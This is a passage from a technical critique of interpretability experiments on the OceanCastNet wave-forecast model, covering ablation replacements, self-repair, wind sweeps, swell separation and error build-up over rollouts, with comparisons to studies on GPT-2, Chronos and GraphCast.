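A confirmed route could still carry something other than wind-sea growth. Wang and colleagues tested what information is carried by the four heads that steer GPT-2's later heads away from the repeated name. Those heads might pass on the name itself or its position in the sentence, so the researchers built inputs in which only one of the two was misleading. Reversing the position signal lowered the score difference from 3.55 to −0.99, while reversing the name signal lowered it only to 1.77, so position mattered more.

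For Group 3, a second reference could keep the storm's wind and replace the swell. A route that mainly carries the effect of the wind should change a lot with the calm-wind reference and much less with the second.

### The channel MLP's weights as a substitute

Zhang and colleagues inferred connections between groups from the product of each channel MLP's weight matrices, W2 × W1, without altering individual routes. The product's 768 rows and 768 columns divide into 8 × 8 tiles. In their heatmaps, each column belongs to a sending group and each row to a receiving group, so the strong incoming connections of Groups 4 and 1 appear as bright rows.

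The hypothesis about Group 3 requires evidence that the group sends output to other groups, which would appear as a bright column. The paper's text describes no such column. Group 4's bright row does include a tile for input from Group 3, so the weights allow a hand-over from Group 3 to Group 4. But if every tile in Group 4's row had a strength of 9 and every other tile a strength of 3, Group 3's column would contain one 9 and seven 3s, like every other column. The matrix would then support a hand-over from any group to Group 4 equally well.

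Even with a bright column, the amount that passes would depend on the values the group sends. A connection of strength 1 carrying a change of 10 has more effect than one of strength 3 carrying a change of 2.

Leaving out the GELU is another problem, because a hidden unit passes on almost nothing when its input is strongly negative. A connection from Group 3 to Group 4 could therefore be active in a storm and inactive in calm weather, and the product of the weights would be the same in both. Zhang and colleagues defend the approximation by citing research on bilinear MLPs, but this support is weak because bilinear MLPs have no activation function such as GELU.

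A better estimate takes the state of the hidden units into account:

J(z) = W2 × D(z) × W1,

where D(z) is a diagonal matrix that holds the slope of GELU at each hidden unit for the input z. Multiplying the tile from Group 3 to Group 4 by the difference between Group 3's storm and calm updates gives an estimate, in latent units, of what passes between them. The estimate is accurate only for small changes, so it can't replace path patching, but it could help to choose which routes to patch. If a normalisation step precedes the MLP, its learned scale factors belong in W1 too, as Lieberum and colleagues did with the corresponding factors in Chinchilla. The analyst can calculate all of this from the published weights and a sample of forecasts.

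One of the removal experiments is also consistent with Group 3 passing its output to Group 4. When Zhang and colleagues removed Group 4, the high waves disappeared from the ten-day forecasts, just as they did without Group 3. If Group 3 supplied the storm waves directly, some of them should have remained. However, the researchers set Group 4 to zero in all 12 blocks of all 40 passes, which could also have cut off information about the current waves that Group 3 needs. The first step of the backward search avoids this problem because it removes nothing. It measures how many metres of the difference between the storm and calm forecasts the decoder gets from Group 4.

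## Removing the component and reading the damage

Path patching alters one route at a time. Zhang and colleagues instead removed whole feature groups from OceanCastNet and compared its wave forecasts with those of the intact model. Most of their evidence for what each group does comes from these removals. Ablation is easy to run and measures a component's total effect, but the result depends on what replaces the component, what else is removed with it, and whether other components compensate.

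### Choosing a replacement

The next stage expects 96 numbers in the group's positions, so an analyst has to replace those numbers rather than remove them. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares the usual replacements and distinguishes two ways they do damage. The first, deletion, removes information about the current input, and only this damage reflects what the component contributes. The second, spoofing, inserts false information, so that later components process the input as if it were a different one or receive a combination of values that never occurred in training.

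| Replacement | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | What happens if the component outputs nothing at all? | The component may never be near zero in normal use. |
| Mean over many inputs | How much does the forecast depend on the component's variation from case to case? | The mean may be a value that never occurs. |
| Value from a random other input | What happens if the component describes different weather from the rest of the model? | The contradiction causes damage of its own. |
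| Value from a matched input, such as the same sea with calm wind | Does the forecast depend on the one factor that differs? | Someone has to construct the match, and the replacement still carries information about the original input. |
| Optimal constant | How well can the rest of the model do without information from the component? | It requires training, and even the best constant may mislead later components slightly. |

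Suppose a component adds 2 metres to the predicted wave height on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and no later component uses its output. Replacing that output with zero changes the prediction by a mean square of 2² + 0.5² = 4.25 m². Replacing it with its mean gives 0.25 m², and replacing it with its value from a random other date gives 0.5 m², because the old and new values vary independently. All three replacements remove the same information about today's waves, but the mean squared change is 17 times as large with zero as with the mean.

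The mean is also the optimal constant in this example, because the output depends linearly on the component. In general, the optimal constant is

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(x, a), M(x))],

where M(x) is the intact model's output for input x, M(x, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, L is the loss, and E is the average over inputs. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average. A random replacement only mixes different constants, and none of them beats the best one. In practice, *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean and improves it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps.

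Li and Janson tested these replacements on GPT-2 small in the task with Mary and John. Replacing the median component with the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing it, 33.0% as much as using the mean, and 17.7% as much as using its value from a random other input. They argue that the excess damage is entirely spoofing, which would account for almost nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component. Zeroing also changed which components looked important. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.590 with the ranking from matched inputs, compared with 0.907 for the optimal constant.

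Zhang and colleagues cite Li and Janson to support zeroing as a standard technique. Zeroing is common, but these results are a reason not to rely on it alone. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses zeroing as a deliberately aggressive test and treats a large loss only as evidence that the model needs the component under complete removal. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) zeroes components first and then repeats the main experiments with means instead of zeros, which would be easy to do for OceanCastNet.

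The analyst would have to choose a mean. A single global mean removes a group's geographic information, while a separate mean for each patch keeps it. A mean for each patch and month also keeps the seasonal cycle. For Group 3, the mean for each patch is probably best, because it tests how much the forecast depends on today's departure from normal conditions.

### Values outside the model's experience

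Suppose one of Group 3's features is about 4 in calm weather and 8 in storms. Zeroing it in a storm changes it by 8, twice the difference between storm and calm. Training adjusted the later blocks to work with values between 4 and 8, so they may not produce sensible output at 0. If the wave field then collapses, this shows only that the network fails when the feature is zero, not that the feature normally supplies the waves.

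Normalisation would spread the disturbance to the other groups. If all eight groups are equally large, zeroing one reduces the root-mean-square size of the latent state by about 6%, and the next normalisation step enlarges the other seven by about 7%. Zeroing a large group such as Group 4 could have a bigger effect. In a ten-day rollout, the zeroing happens 12 × 40 = 480 times, and every pass after the first starts from waves that the damaged model predicted, which may be unlike any it received in training.

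### OceanCastNet without some of its groups

Zhang and colleagues ran two kinds of experiment with realistic winds. In the first, they averaged the model's output over 146 samples from 2020, once keeping only one group's contribution (isolation) and once zeroing that group (ablation). In the second, they ran 32 ten-day forecasts of 40 steps each, with and without the group, and pooled the predictions from steps 9 to 40. The table summarises the ten-day forecasts.

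| Removed | Wave height | Wave period | Wave direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 3 | Waves above 4 metres vanish | The peak moves from 8–10 seconds to 6–8 | Not described |
| Group 1 | Shifts upwards | The peak moves to 12 seconds or more | Not described |
| Group 4 | Collapses to a sharp peak near 1 metre | A new peak forms at 4–6 seconds, and periods above 8 seconds largely disappear | Bunches between 0 and 90 degrees |
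| Group 5 | Slightly more waves below 2 metres | The tail above 10 seconds vanishes | Almost unchanged |
| Groups 1 and 4 | Collapses to a sharp, low peak | Collapses to a sharp, low peak | The same bias as without Group 4 alone |

The average maps broadly agree. Without Group 3, the swell remains but the storm tracks are calm. Group 4 alone produces a static map with sharp coastlines and the familiar global pattern of swell, while the model without it predicts low, nearly uniform waves. Without Group 1, the waves are slightly higher and their periods much longer. The captions for the Group 1 and Group 4 maps each name the other group as the one removed, which contradicts the text. The ten-day results match the text, so the captions are probably wrong.

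The shorter periods without Group 3 are unexpected if the group calculates only wind-sea. Wind-sea usually has a shorter period than swell, so removing it should lengthen the mean period. But storm waves become swell as they travel away, and a model that can't produce them will have too little long-period swell within days. Group 3's slot may also hold information about swell. A single-pass forecast could help distinguish these explanations, because it covers only six hours, which is too short for most storm waves to leave the storm.

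Zhang and colleagues compare Group 1 to dissipation because heights and periods rise when the group is removed. A constant offset could produce the same result. If the group always subtracted 2 seconds from the period, zeroing it would lengthen the period everywhere, even though the group calculated nothing about energy loss. Replacing the group's output with its mean would keep the offset. If heights and periods then stopped rising, the case for dissipation would be much weaker.

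They compare Group 5 to the transfer of energy between waves of different lengths, partly because removing it affects long swell but not the directions. The hypothesis is reasonable, but removing a group that only stored information about long swell would have the same effect.

From the joint removal of Groups 1 and 4, they conclude that the direction calculation depends on Group 4 whether or not Group 1 is removed. The result does show that the two effects aren't additive. But removing Group 4 alone already reduces the forecast sea to low, uniform waves, so also removing Group 1 may have little or nothing left to change.

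The experiments also lack a baseline. Zhang and colleagues do not report removing Groups 0, 2, 6 or 7. If removing Group 0 also eliminated waves above 4 metres, the result for Group 3 would be little evidence about the role of wind. Removing 96 randomly chosen features would be another useful control. Their histograms compare the damaged model with the intact one, so they show only how much the forecast changes. Determining whether it gets worse requires a comparison with observed or reanalysed waves.

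The referee suggested separating the results by sea state, using the swell share of wave energy, H²_swell / H²_total. For a 3-metre sea with 2.4 metres of swell, this share is 64%. If Group 3 calculates wind-sea, removing it should damage the forecast most where the swell share is low.

### What a zeroed group takes with it

A group's slot also holds values from the encoder and the channel MLPs, so zeroing it in all 12 blocks erases what other groups stored there and stops them from reading it later.

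In the earlier example of a 3-metre sea, Group 4's slot ended up with 2.8 metres, of which Group 3's filter calculated 1.8. Zeroing the slot at the end removes all 2.8 metres, although Group 4's filter did nothing. The collapse without Group 4 could therefore mean that the network uses Group 4's slot as a common store. Group 4's large share of the output and its strong incoming connections would also fit this explanation.

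Zhang and colleagues do not specify whether they zeroed the whole slot after each block or only what the block had added. If they zeroed only the additions, the encoder's information and the positional embedding survived. If they zeroed the whole slot, both were lost, but Group 3 could still have influenced the forecast once, because its filter in block 0 runs before the first zeroing and the channel MLP in that block can pass the result to other groups. Their public code should show which they did.

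To test the groups' own calculations, the analyst should remove only the filter updates from the slot, as in path patching. In a separate run, removing what the channel MLPs write to the slot would measure the slot's use as storage.

### Storm waves in Group 3's own output

The isolation map for Group 3 shows wind-sea in the storm tracks and almost nothing in the regions dominated by swell. This counts somewhat against the explanation that the group mainly prepares results for other groups, because the storm waves should then appear mainly in those groups' decoded output. The map fits a direct contribution in stormy regions at least as well as a hidden intermediate role.

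The three published maps could show which is closer to the truth. Suppose the isolation map decodes Group 3's final values, and the ablation empties its slot. With y for the intact forecast and a prime for values after the removal,

y − y′ = W_3 h_3(12) + the sum, over the other seven groups, of W_g [h_g(12) − h_g′(12)].

The left side is the control map minus the ablation map. The first term on the right is the isolation map (without any constant in the decoder), and the rest is the change in the other groups' contributions. The equation also holds for averages over the 146 samples.

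For instance, if the waves in a storm track average 5 metres in the control map and 3.2 metres without Group 3, the loss is 1.8 metres. An isolation map showing 1.7 metres there would mean nearly all the loss is direct. If it showed 0.4 metres, the other groups would account for 1.4 metres, which could come from a hand-over or from the disturbance caused by zeroing or normalisation. Separating these possibilities would then require path patching. The subtraction uses the data behind the existing maps, so it needs no new model runs.

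### Backups and joint removal

Even a clean removal can make a component look less important than it is if others compensate for its loss. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small, and McGrath and colleagues later named this kind of self-repair the Hydra effect in 2023, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* reports that the most systematic study since then, by Rushing and Nanda, concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. Rushing and Nanda found late neurons that oppose an earlier head and do so less when it is removed, and they attributed part of the repair to normalisation.

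To test whether cancelling components alone explain the repair, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) changes a component gradually. For two matched inputs on which the component has the values a and a′, it sets the component to

a(λ) = (a + a′)/2 + λ(a − a′)/2.

At a dose of λ = 1, the component keeps its original value; at 0 it takes the midpoint, and at −1 the value from the other input. The λ that corresponds to zeroing depends on the feature. For the feature that is 8 in storms and 4 in calm weather, zero corresponds to λ = −3, far beyond the calm value. For a feature that is 2 in storms and −2 in calm weather, zero is the midpoint, λ = 0.

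In the experiments, four language models judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers changed these neurons by different doses and measured how the contributions of 81 later directions in the latent state responded. For 68 of the directions, the contribution changed reliably and almost linearly with the dose; 52 of these opposed the main neurons and 16 reinforced them. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the contributions at intermediate doses fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91. The response of a backup that switches on only after a serious loss would instead stay flat at first and then rise. Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation examined.

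This is good evidence that much apparent repair is cancellation, but the study chose its directions because they promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. It doesn't show that wave models lack genuine backups. An analyst can look for them by removing two components together and calculating the interaction:

interaction = loss from removing both − the sum of the two separate losses.

In the toy wave model where C backs up B, removing B lowers the forecast by 0.5 metres, removing C does not change it, and removing both lowers it by 4.5 metres, so the interaction is 4 metres. The interaction is also 4 metres in the variant where a later component cancels B. In that variant, removing B lowers the forecast by 0.5 metres, removing the cancelling component raises it by 4 metres, and removing both lowers it by 0.5 metres. The analyst therefore needs the separate effects to distinguish the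 two cases. Removing a backup alone has little effect, whereas removing a cancelling component alone moves the forecast in the opposite direction from removing B.

Groups 1 and 4 are a poor pair for finding backups, because removing either one alone already does serious damage. Group 5 and the four untested groups are better candidates, since a backup may explain why removing Group 5 does so little damage. Testing all 256 combinations of present and absent groups is feasible with only eight groups. On the 146 samples, this would take 37,376 single passes, about as many as 29 sets of the published ten-day forecasts.

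*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) uses a mathematical model to reach a similar conclusion about redundancy, that a component may matter even if removing it does no harm. The size of the interaction also indicated how well the theory fitted trained networks. However, a cutoff that seemed to work on the first 14 ablation set-ups failed on the next 25, so there is no established threshold for a large interaction.

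### Removing single features from Chronos

*Dissecting Chronos* (Mishra, 2026) provides some of the most direct evidence from another forecast model. Chronos-T5-Large is a general time-series model with 710 million parameters. Its encoder reads past values, and its decoder predicts future ones. Mishra trained sparse autoencoders, each with 8,192 features, on the latent state at several depths, and zeroed single features in three of the encoder's 24 blocks. Mishra measured the damage with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a predicted range of outcomes with what happened. A lower score is better, and for a single-value forecast the score equals the absolute error.

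All 392 removals worsened the score. The largest increase, 38.61, came from removing a feature in the middle of the encoder (block 11), where the median increase was 1.26. The largest increase was 26.32 within block 5 and 11.65 within the final block (23). Yet features in the final block were the easiest to interpret. Mishra could match 59.8% of them to a concept such as seasonality or a trend, but only 25.8% of those in block 11.

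Removing many features together gave a different result. When Mishra removed up to 64 of them one after another, the score rose from 2.61 to 25.32 in block 11 but fell from 3.62 to 2.73 in the final block. In a larger test with 200 features, the final block's score hardly changed. Mishra suggests that some of these features help with other kinds of data but make forecasts worse on the test set, which contains measurements from electricity transformers.

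That explanation is hard to reconcile with the single removals, since removing any one feature from the same block made the forecast worse. In the larger test, removing each of the 200 features did nearly the same damage, 2.37 on average with a standard deviation of 0.03. A fault in the comparison is more likely. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the latent state imperfectly, so substituting the rebuilt state does some damage even if no feature is missing. If the single removals were compared with the intact model, the same rebuilding error would be included in every result and could account for most of the 2.37.

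The starting scores for the three blocks, 7.05, 2.61 and 3.62, also suggest a shared error, because an intact model should score roughly the same wherever the analyst plans to intervene. The harm done by every removal is therefore weak evidence that every feature matters. The wide spread in block 11 is more convincing, because a shared error can't explain why removing one feature did 30 times as much damage as the median removal. Even so, removing that feature alone did more damage than removing 64 together, and these tests used only 256 stretches of data with four sampled forecasts for each.

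The Chronos encoder affects the forecast only through the decoder, so the effects of removing its features are all indirect. The study shows that an intermediate feature can matter a great deal to a forecast, but there are no direct contributions to compare with the damage from removal.

### Strengthening and weakening a cyclone feature in GraphCast

In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 features on the eighth of GraphCast's 16 processor blocks. They added the autoencoder's error back after every change, so that errors in the rebuilt state would not affect the forecast. One feature was active around tropical cyclones. It detected them with an F1 score of 0.48, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.01 for the best single entry of the latent state.

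A further test scaled the feature instead of removing it. In a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida starting on 28 August 2021, the feature's activation was multiplied by factors between 0.5 and 1.5 at each of the 40 steps. Larger factors produced a stronger hurricane, as measured by maximum wind and minimum pressure. The storm kept roughly the same track except at 1.5, where it grew without limit. At intermediate factors, the winds and pressures around the eye remained in physical balance, and other cyclones responded similarly.

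This is better evidence of a causal role than a collapse after zeroing, because small changes keep the model close to normal conditions and a steady response in both directions is hard to attribute to a general malfunction. But MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge that the balance between wind and pressure could reflect self-repair in later blocks rather than the feature itself. They also did not separate the feature's direct effect from its effect through those blocks.

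The same approach would work for Group 3's filters. Suppose removing their updates completely lowers the forecast storm waves by 3 metres. If a 10% reduction lowers them by about 0.3 metres, the effect is roughly proportional, and complete removal is a fair measure of the filters' normal influence. If a 50% reduction lowers them by only 0.2 metres, most of the damage occurs at larger reductions, further from normal conditions, and the analyst should suspect a backup or an abnormal state.

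### Amplifying the most active features

In *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, Yıldırım (2026) examined whether a much smaller forecasting model, a single-layer version of PatchTST, relies on superposition, meaning that it represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. Yıldırım trained sparse autoencoders on the layer's feed-forward network, its equivalent of an MLP, and amplified the ten most active features fivefold. Across eight datasets and four forecast lengths, the predictions changed by only 0.031 standard deviations of the data on average, and never by more than 0.061.

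Zeroing the whole feed-forward network had much larger effects, changing the mean squared error by −6.6% to +131.4%. The error increased in 29 of the 32 settings in the study's table (the text gives 28). The network as a whole was clearly useful, even though its most active features individually had little influence.

Yıldırım interprets the small shifts as a sign that the model spreads its calculation over many features. The study did not amplify less active features for comparison, so it can't show whether the most active ones were unusually unimportant. It does largely rule out a hand-over like the one proposed for Group 3, because the model has only one layer and no later block could have used the features' output.

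## Varying the input conditions and running longer forecasts

Most of the removals in OceanCastNet used real winds, and Zhang and colleagues averaged or pooled the results over the whole ocean. These figures can hide a contribution that is large only in storms or only after many steps. The analyst has to vary the input conditions and the forecast length to detect such a contribution.

The invented figures below show how a group could have an average share close to Group 3's 13% while supplying over a third of the wave height in storms.

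| Wind | Part of the ocean | Mean wave height | Group's contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 50% | 2 m | 0 m | 0% |
| Moderate | 40% | 2.5 m | 0.3 m | 12% |
| Storm | 10% | 6 m | 2.1 m | 35% |
| All | 100% | 2.6 m | 0.33 m | 13% |

Storms cover a tenth of this ocean but account for 64% of the group's total contribution.

### The wind sweep

To see how Group 3 responds to wind, Zhang and colleagues ran 145 simulations, each with a constant, uniform east–west wind over the whole ocean, at speeds from 0 to 30 m/s. After 10 steps (60 hours), they averaged the predicted wave height over the globe and decoded Group 3's values from the last block.

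At wind speeds below about 7.5 m/s, the group's contribution to wave height was near zero or negative. Above that speed, it rose sharply to a peak of over 35%.

They also compared the average wave height with the Pierson-Moskowitz curve, which gives the height of the waves in a fully developed sea. LibreTexts' *Ocean Wave Spectra* explains the idea: if the wind blows steadily for long enough over a large enough area, the waves come into equilibrium with it. "Long enough" means roughly ten thousand wave periods. Resio (1999) gives the relation between wind and height in a form that dates from 1947:

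H = λu²/g,

where u is the wind speed, g is gravity and λ is a constant without units. With λ at about 0.22, a common value for the wind at a height of 10 metres, the waves reach 2.2 metres at 10 m/s, 9 metres at 20 m/s and 20 metres at 30 m/s.

The model's average followed this curve closely, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model has learned realistic wave growth. The 60 hours are about long enough for the comparison, because at 20 m/s the dominant waves have a period of about 15 seconds, and ten thousand periods take about 42 hours.

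Still, the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Moskowitz (1964) derived the relation from spectra for winds of 20 to 40 knots (10 to 21 m/s), only about a third of the range in the sweep. The curve also describes open water, whereas a global average includes water close to the sheltered side of continents, where waves have had little room to grow. At zero wind the curve gives no waves, although real swell lasts for days after the wind drops. Zhang and colleagues do not state what the starting seas were, but if they were ordinary, a realistic average should probably lie above the curve in light winds and somewhat below it in strong ones.

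### Negative percentages

Some of the sweep's percentages are negative, so they are probably signed shares (the group's term divided by the whole output), unlike the 13% in the share chart. For example, if Group 3 subtracts 0.05 metres and the whole output is a sea height of 0.5 metres, its signed share is −10%.

The result would also depend on the units. Zhang and colleagues describe the decoded positional embedding as unitless, which suggests that the decoder works with standardised heights, meaning the height minus its long-term mean, divided by its standard deviation. If the mean is 2.5 metres and the standard deviation is 1.5 metres, a 1-metre sea has the value −1 and a 4-metre sea has the value +1. A group that adds 0.2 in both cases then has a signed share of −20% in the low sea and +20% in the high one. Part of the change around 7.5 m/s could therefore come from the standardised height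 changing sign, rather than from a change in the group's own output.

The archived code should contain the formula. A plot of the group's term in metres against wind speed would avoid the problem.

### A direct contribution in strong winds

If the percentages are roughly right, the sweep supports the explanation that Group 3 matters mainly in storms. Its share peaks at 35%, which is 2.8 times an even share, and all of that is direct because it was measured at the last block. Such a large direct share fits poorly with Zhang and colleagues' original suggestion that the group's role is not to be the final output, although they present the sweep as support for their account of Group 3.

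The sweep does not rule out a hand-over, because other groups supply most of the extra wave height. Suppose the peak occurs at 20 m/s and the model matches the Pierson-Moskowitz curve exactly. Between 7.5 and 20 m/s, the waves grow by 7.7 metres, from 1.3 to 9.0. Group 3's term grows from about zero to 3.1 metres, so the other seven groups supply the remaining 4.6 metres. They might get this from Group 3 or calculate it directly from the wind, which reaches every group through the encoder.

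The analyst could repeat the run at 20 m/s with Group 3's filter updates held at their values from the run at 5 m/s. A loss of about 3 metres would mean that the group acts almost entirely through the decoder. A loss of 7 metres would mean that other groups depend on what it computes, and the analyst could then use path patching to identify them.

It would also help to record Group 3's contribution at each of the 10 steps. Waves grow fastest at the start, when the wind is moving much faster than they are. According to Resio, in essentially all theories of wind input, the wind stops transferring momentum directly to the waves as their speed approaches its own. After 60 hours of steady wind, the sea has therefore almost stopped growing. If Group 3 calculates how much the waves grow in each step, its contribution in metres should be largest at first and then decline. If its slot stores the height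 of the wind-sea, its contribution should increase as the sea builds. The large contribution after 60 hours fits the storage explanation better, but it isn't conclusive, because even in a fully developed sea the shorter waves keep gaining energy from the wind and losing it by breaking.

### More realistic winds

A wind with the same speed and direction over the whole planet is unlike anything in the training data. Even much milder simplifications rarely hold at sea. The Coastal Engineering Manual's *EM 1110-2-1100 (Part II)* cautions that a wind that rises quickly, far from any coast, is rare in nature. Moskowitz found that wind speed alone did not properly describe the state of the sea in a randomly chosen set of observations. OceanCastNet learned from seas like these, so its response to a global wind of 30 m/s may be a poor guide to how it handles a real storm with the same wind.

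The analyst can study the effect of wind speed more safely using ordinary forecasts. The 146 samples that Zhang and colleagues used for their average maps contain 525,600 patches, including land. The analyst can sort the ocean patches by local wind speed and average Group 3's contribution within each class. But strong winds are more common at high latitudes, so a group that stored a fixed map of the Southern Ocean would seem to respond to wind. Comparing windy and calm days at the same patch removes this bias.

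Windy days also tend to have high waves already, so sorting can't show that the wind causes the difference. To test whether it does, the analyst can multiply the wind in real cases by factors such as 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2 while leaving the waves unchanged. Each storm keeps its shape and position, and the inputs stay close to the training data.

### Group 1 under fixed winds

Zhang and colleagues also used uniform winds to study Group 1, which they compare to dissipation. They ran ten-day forecasts at 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 m/s, with and without the group. Removing it made the waves higher at every wind speed.

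The paper's two descriptions of this result are hard to reconcile. The abstract calls Group 1 a "state-dependent" operator, meaning that its effect varies with the conditions. The results section calls it a constant brake and contrasts it with state-dependent behaviour. The rise at all five speeds fits both descriptions because it shows only the direction of the effect.

The size of the rise would be more informative. If removing Group 1 adds 0.5 metres at every speed, the group subtracts a constant, perhaps to correct an offset elsewhere in the network. If it adds 0.1 metres in calm weather and 2 metres at 20 m/s, the group's effect depends on the sea state, as real dissipation does, since whitecaps are rare in light winds and common in gales. The rise could also be constant as a percentage but vary in metres. On the Pierson-Moskowitz curve, a 20% rise is 0.4 metres at 10 m/s and 1.8 metres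 at 20 m/s.

Zhang and colleagues do not report the same experiment for Group 3. It would be a good check on the wind sweep, because if the group is inactive below 7.5 m/s, removing it should change almost nothing in that range.

### Separating wind-sea from swell

The referee proposed a test that needs no artificial wind. *Review of "A Glass-Box Framework for Interpreting Source-Term–Related Functional Modules"* suggests splitting the cases by the swell fraction, the part of the wave energy that is swell. OceanCastNet doesn't predict wind-sea and swell separately, but ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather and waves on which it was trained, provides both. Wave energy is proportional to the square of the height, so the heights combine as squares:

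H²_total = H²_wind-sea + H²_swell.

The referee asked how the contributions, activations and ablation damage of Groups 1, 3 and 4 differ between seas dominated by wind-sea and seas dominated by swell. If Group 3 is the wind input, it should contribute relatively more where wind-sea dominates. If Group 4 represents swell or climatology, it should matter more where swell dominates. This comparison would provide stronger evidence than the decoded maps, because the classification of seas comes from outside the model and doesn't depend on anyone's visual impression of a group's output.

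For Group 3, however, the referee's prediction holds whether the group supplies storm waves directly or through other groups. The analyst can distinguish these cases by measuring the direct contribution and the ablation damage separately. The figures in this table are invented and are in metres of wave height.

| Explanation | Wind-sea dominates: direct contribution | Wind-sea dominates: loss after removal | Swell dominates: direct contribution | Swell dominates: loss after removal |
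|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other groups use Group 3's result | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Group 3 supplies the storm waves directly | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Group 3 has no special link to wind-sea | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The referee made no specific prediction for Group 1. If the group represents energy lost in whitecaps, removing it should raise the forecast waves more where wind-sea dominates than where swell does. If it instead applies constant damping, removing it would have about the same effect in both conditions.

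Cases with different swell fractions can also differ greatly in wave height. A breeze that raises 0.4 metres of wind-sea on 0.2 metres of swell gives a swell fraction of 20%, while a storm with 5 metres of each gives 50%. The analyst should therefore compare cases with similar total heights. The analyst should also remove the component for only one step, because over a longer run the missing storm waves can reduce the swell.

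### Build-up over a rollout

Suppose that removing a component lowers the predicted wave height by 0.05 metres in each step, and that 95% of any existing loss carries over to the next step. With d(n) for the loss after n steps,

d(n) = 0.95 × d(n−1) + 0.05,

which, starting from zero, gives d(n) = 1 − 0.95ⁿ metres. The loss is 0.05 metres after one step, 0.40 metres after 10 and 0.87 metres after 40, and it levels off at 1 metre. In a 2-metre sea, an analyst could easily dismiss the loss after one step, which is 2.5% of the height, but not the loss after ten days, which is over 40%.

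The loss after 40 steps depends heavily on how much of it carries over from each step to the next. It is 1.66 metres if 99% carries over instead of 95%. If each step enlarged the existing loss by 5%, it would reach 6 metres.

The analyst can estimate the carry-over by raising the starting waves by 0.1 metres and measuring how much of the increase is left after one step. The increase should apply to both input wave fields, the current one and the one from six hours earlier. It is best to measure what remains over a wide area, because swell with a period of 12 seconds travels about 200 km in six hours. Carry-over probably also varies with conditions, since the model receives the correct wind at every step and can use it to rebuild missing wind-sea, but not missing swell from a distant storm.

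The published experiments are harder to compare because the loss builds up over successive steps and the experiments cover different numbers of steps. The wind sweep ended after 10 steps, the removal of Group 1 under fixed winds lasted 40, and the histograms from the ten-day forecasts pool steps 9 to 40. In the example with 95% carry-over, the loss grows from 0.37 metres at step 9 to 0.87 metres at step 40.

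Error build-up could also exaggerate the apparent role of Group 1. Removing this group lengthened the most common wave period in the ten-day forecasts by roughly 3 seconds or more. With 95% of the error carried over to the next step, a new error of only 0.22 seconds per step would produce an average shift of 3 seconds over steps 9 to 40. But the average maps from the 146 samples also showed much longer periods without Group 1. If those maps come from single-step forecasts, as their description suggests, build-up can't be the main explanation.

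### Removal at a single step

A long ablation combines what the component does within each step with the effect of starting from waves that earlier removals have already changed. To separate them, let x be the waves at the start of a given step in the intact run, and x′ the waves at the same time in the run without the component. G is the intact model's calculation for that step, and G′ is the same calculation without the component. The difference between the two runs at the end of the step is then

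G′(x′) − G(x) = [G′(x) − G(x)] + [G′(x′) − G′(x)].

The difference G′(x) − G(x) is the effect of removing the component at this step alone, starting from the intact run's waves. It takes one extra pass to calculate. The remainder, G′(x′) − G′(x), comes from the altered starting waves. In the example, the loss of 0.87 metres at step 40 consists of 0.05 metres from that step and 0.82 metres carried over from earlier steps.

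The 0.05 metres includes both the direct and indirect effects within the step. If the direct effect is 0.01 metres, the remaining 0.04 metres reaches the output through other components. Most of the difference between the direct effect and the ten-day loss of 0.87 metres builds up over the ten days, so an analyst who attributed all of it to other components would overstate the indirect effect.

A related test removes the component only at step 1. The loss shrinks from 0.05 metres at step 1 to 0.0475 at step 2 and 0.007 at step 40. If the effects of separate removals add together, the losses remaining at step 40 from removals at all 40 steps sum to 0.87 metres, the loss in the long ablation. A much larger loss in the long ablation would show that repeated removal does extra damage, perhaps by pushing the model into sea conditions absent from its training data.

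*Evaluating The Functional Realism Of Deep Learning Rainfall-Runoff Models* (earthstuff) describes a similar test of networks that predict river flow, measuring how the forecast responds over time to a brief change in rainfall or temperature. The test covered 672 North American river basins where the networks predicted the flow well. In more than 70% of the basins fed mainly by rain, a short rise in temperature increased the predicted flow even when no rain fell. The test changed the inputs, not the components, but it shows that a model can forecast accurately and still respond implausibly, which is another reason not to rely on the match with the Pierson-Moskowitz curve.

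Removing Group 3 for a single step is most useful in the middle of a mature storm, when the model already receives high waves as input. Suppose the intact model predicts 6 metres. If the removal lowers this to 5.5 metres, all waves above 4 metres probably disappear from the ten-day forecasts because the group normally adds a little wave height in each step, and these additions build up. If the height falls to 3 metres, the group's slot must also hold part of the existing sea, because waves that high don't lose half their height in six hours merely for lack of wind.

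## Testing whether the assigned role survives retraining

Removing a group, patching a route or varying the wind can show what Group 3 does in one set of trained weights. Zhang and colleagues also draw a conclusion about training, writing that OceanCastNet "autonomously converged" on a solution that works like the source terms of the physical wave models. They offer their method as a blueprint for other models of the Earth system. But they have only one trained model as evidence for that conclusion, because the 146 samples, 32 ten-day forecasts and 145 wind simulations all came from the same weights, version 1.0.

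Training starts from random weights, so a second run on the same data would end with different weights. The new network might forecast just as well and again have one group that calculates wind-sea. It might instead split that calculation between two groups or spread it over all eight. In that case, the label "wind-input operator" would describe only the result of one training run.

Some uses of the analysis don't require a second training run. Zhang and colleagues suggest fine-tuning only Groups 3 and 5 on data from extreme storms, or imposing physical laws on those groups. For this purpose, the groups need to have their assigned roles only in the weights being fine-tuned, but the next version of the model would need a new analysis.

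### The referee's objections and the authors' case

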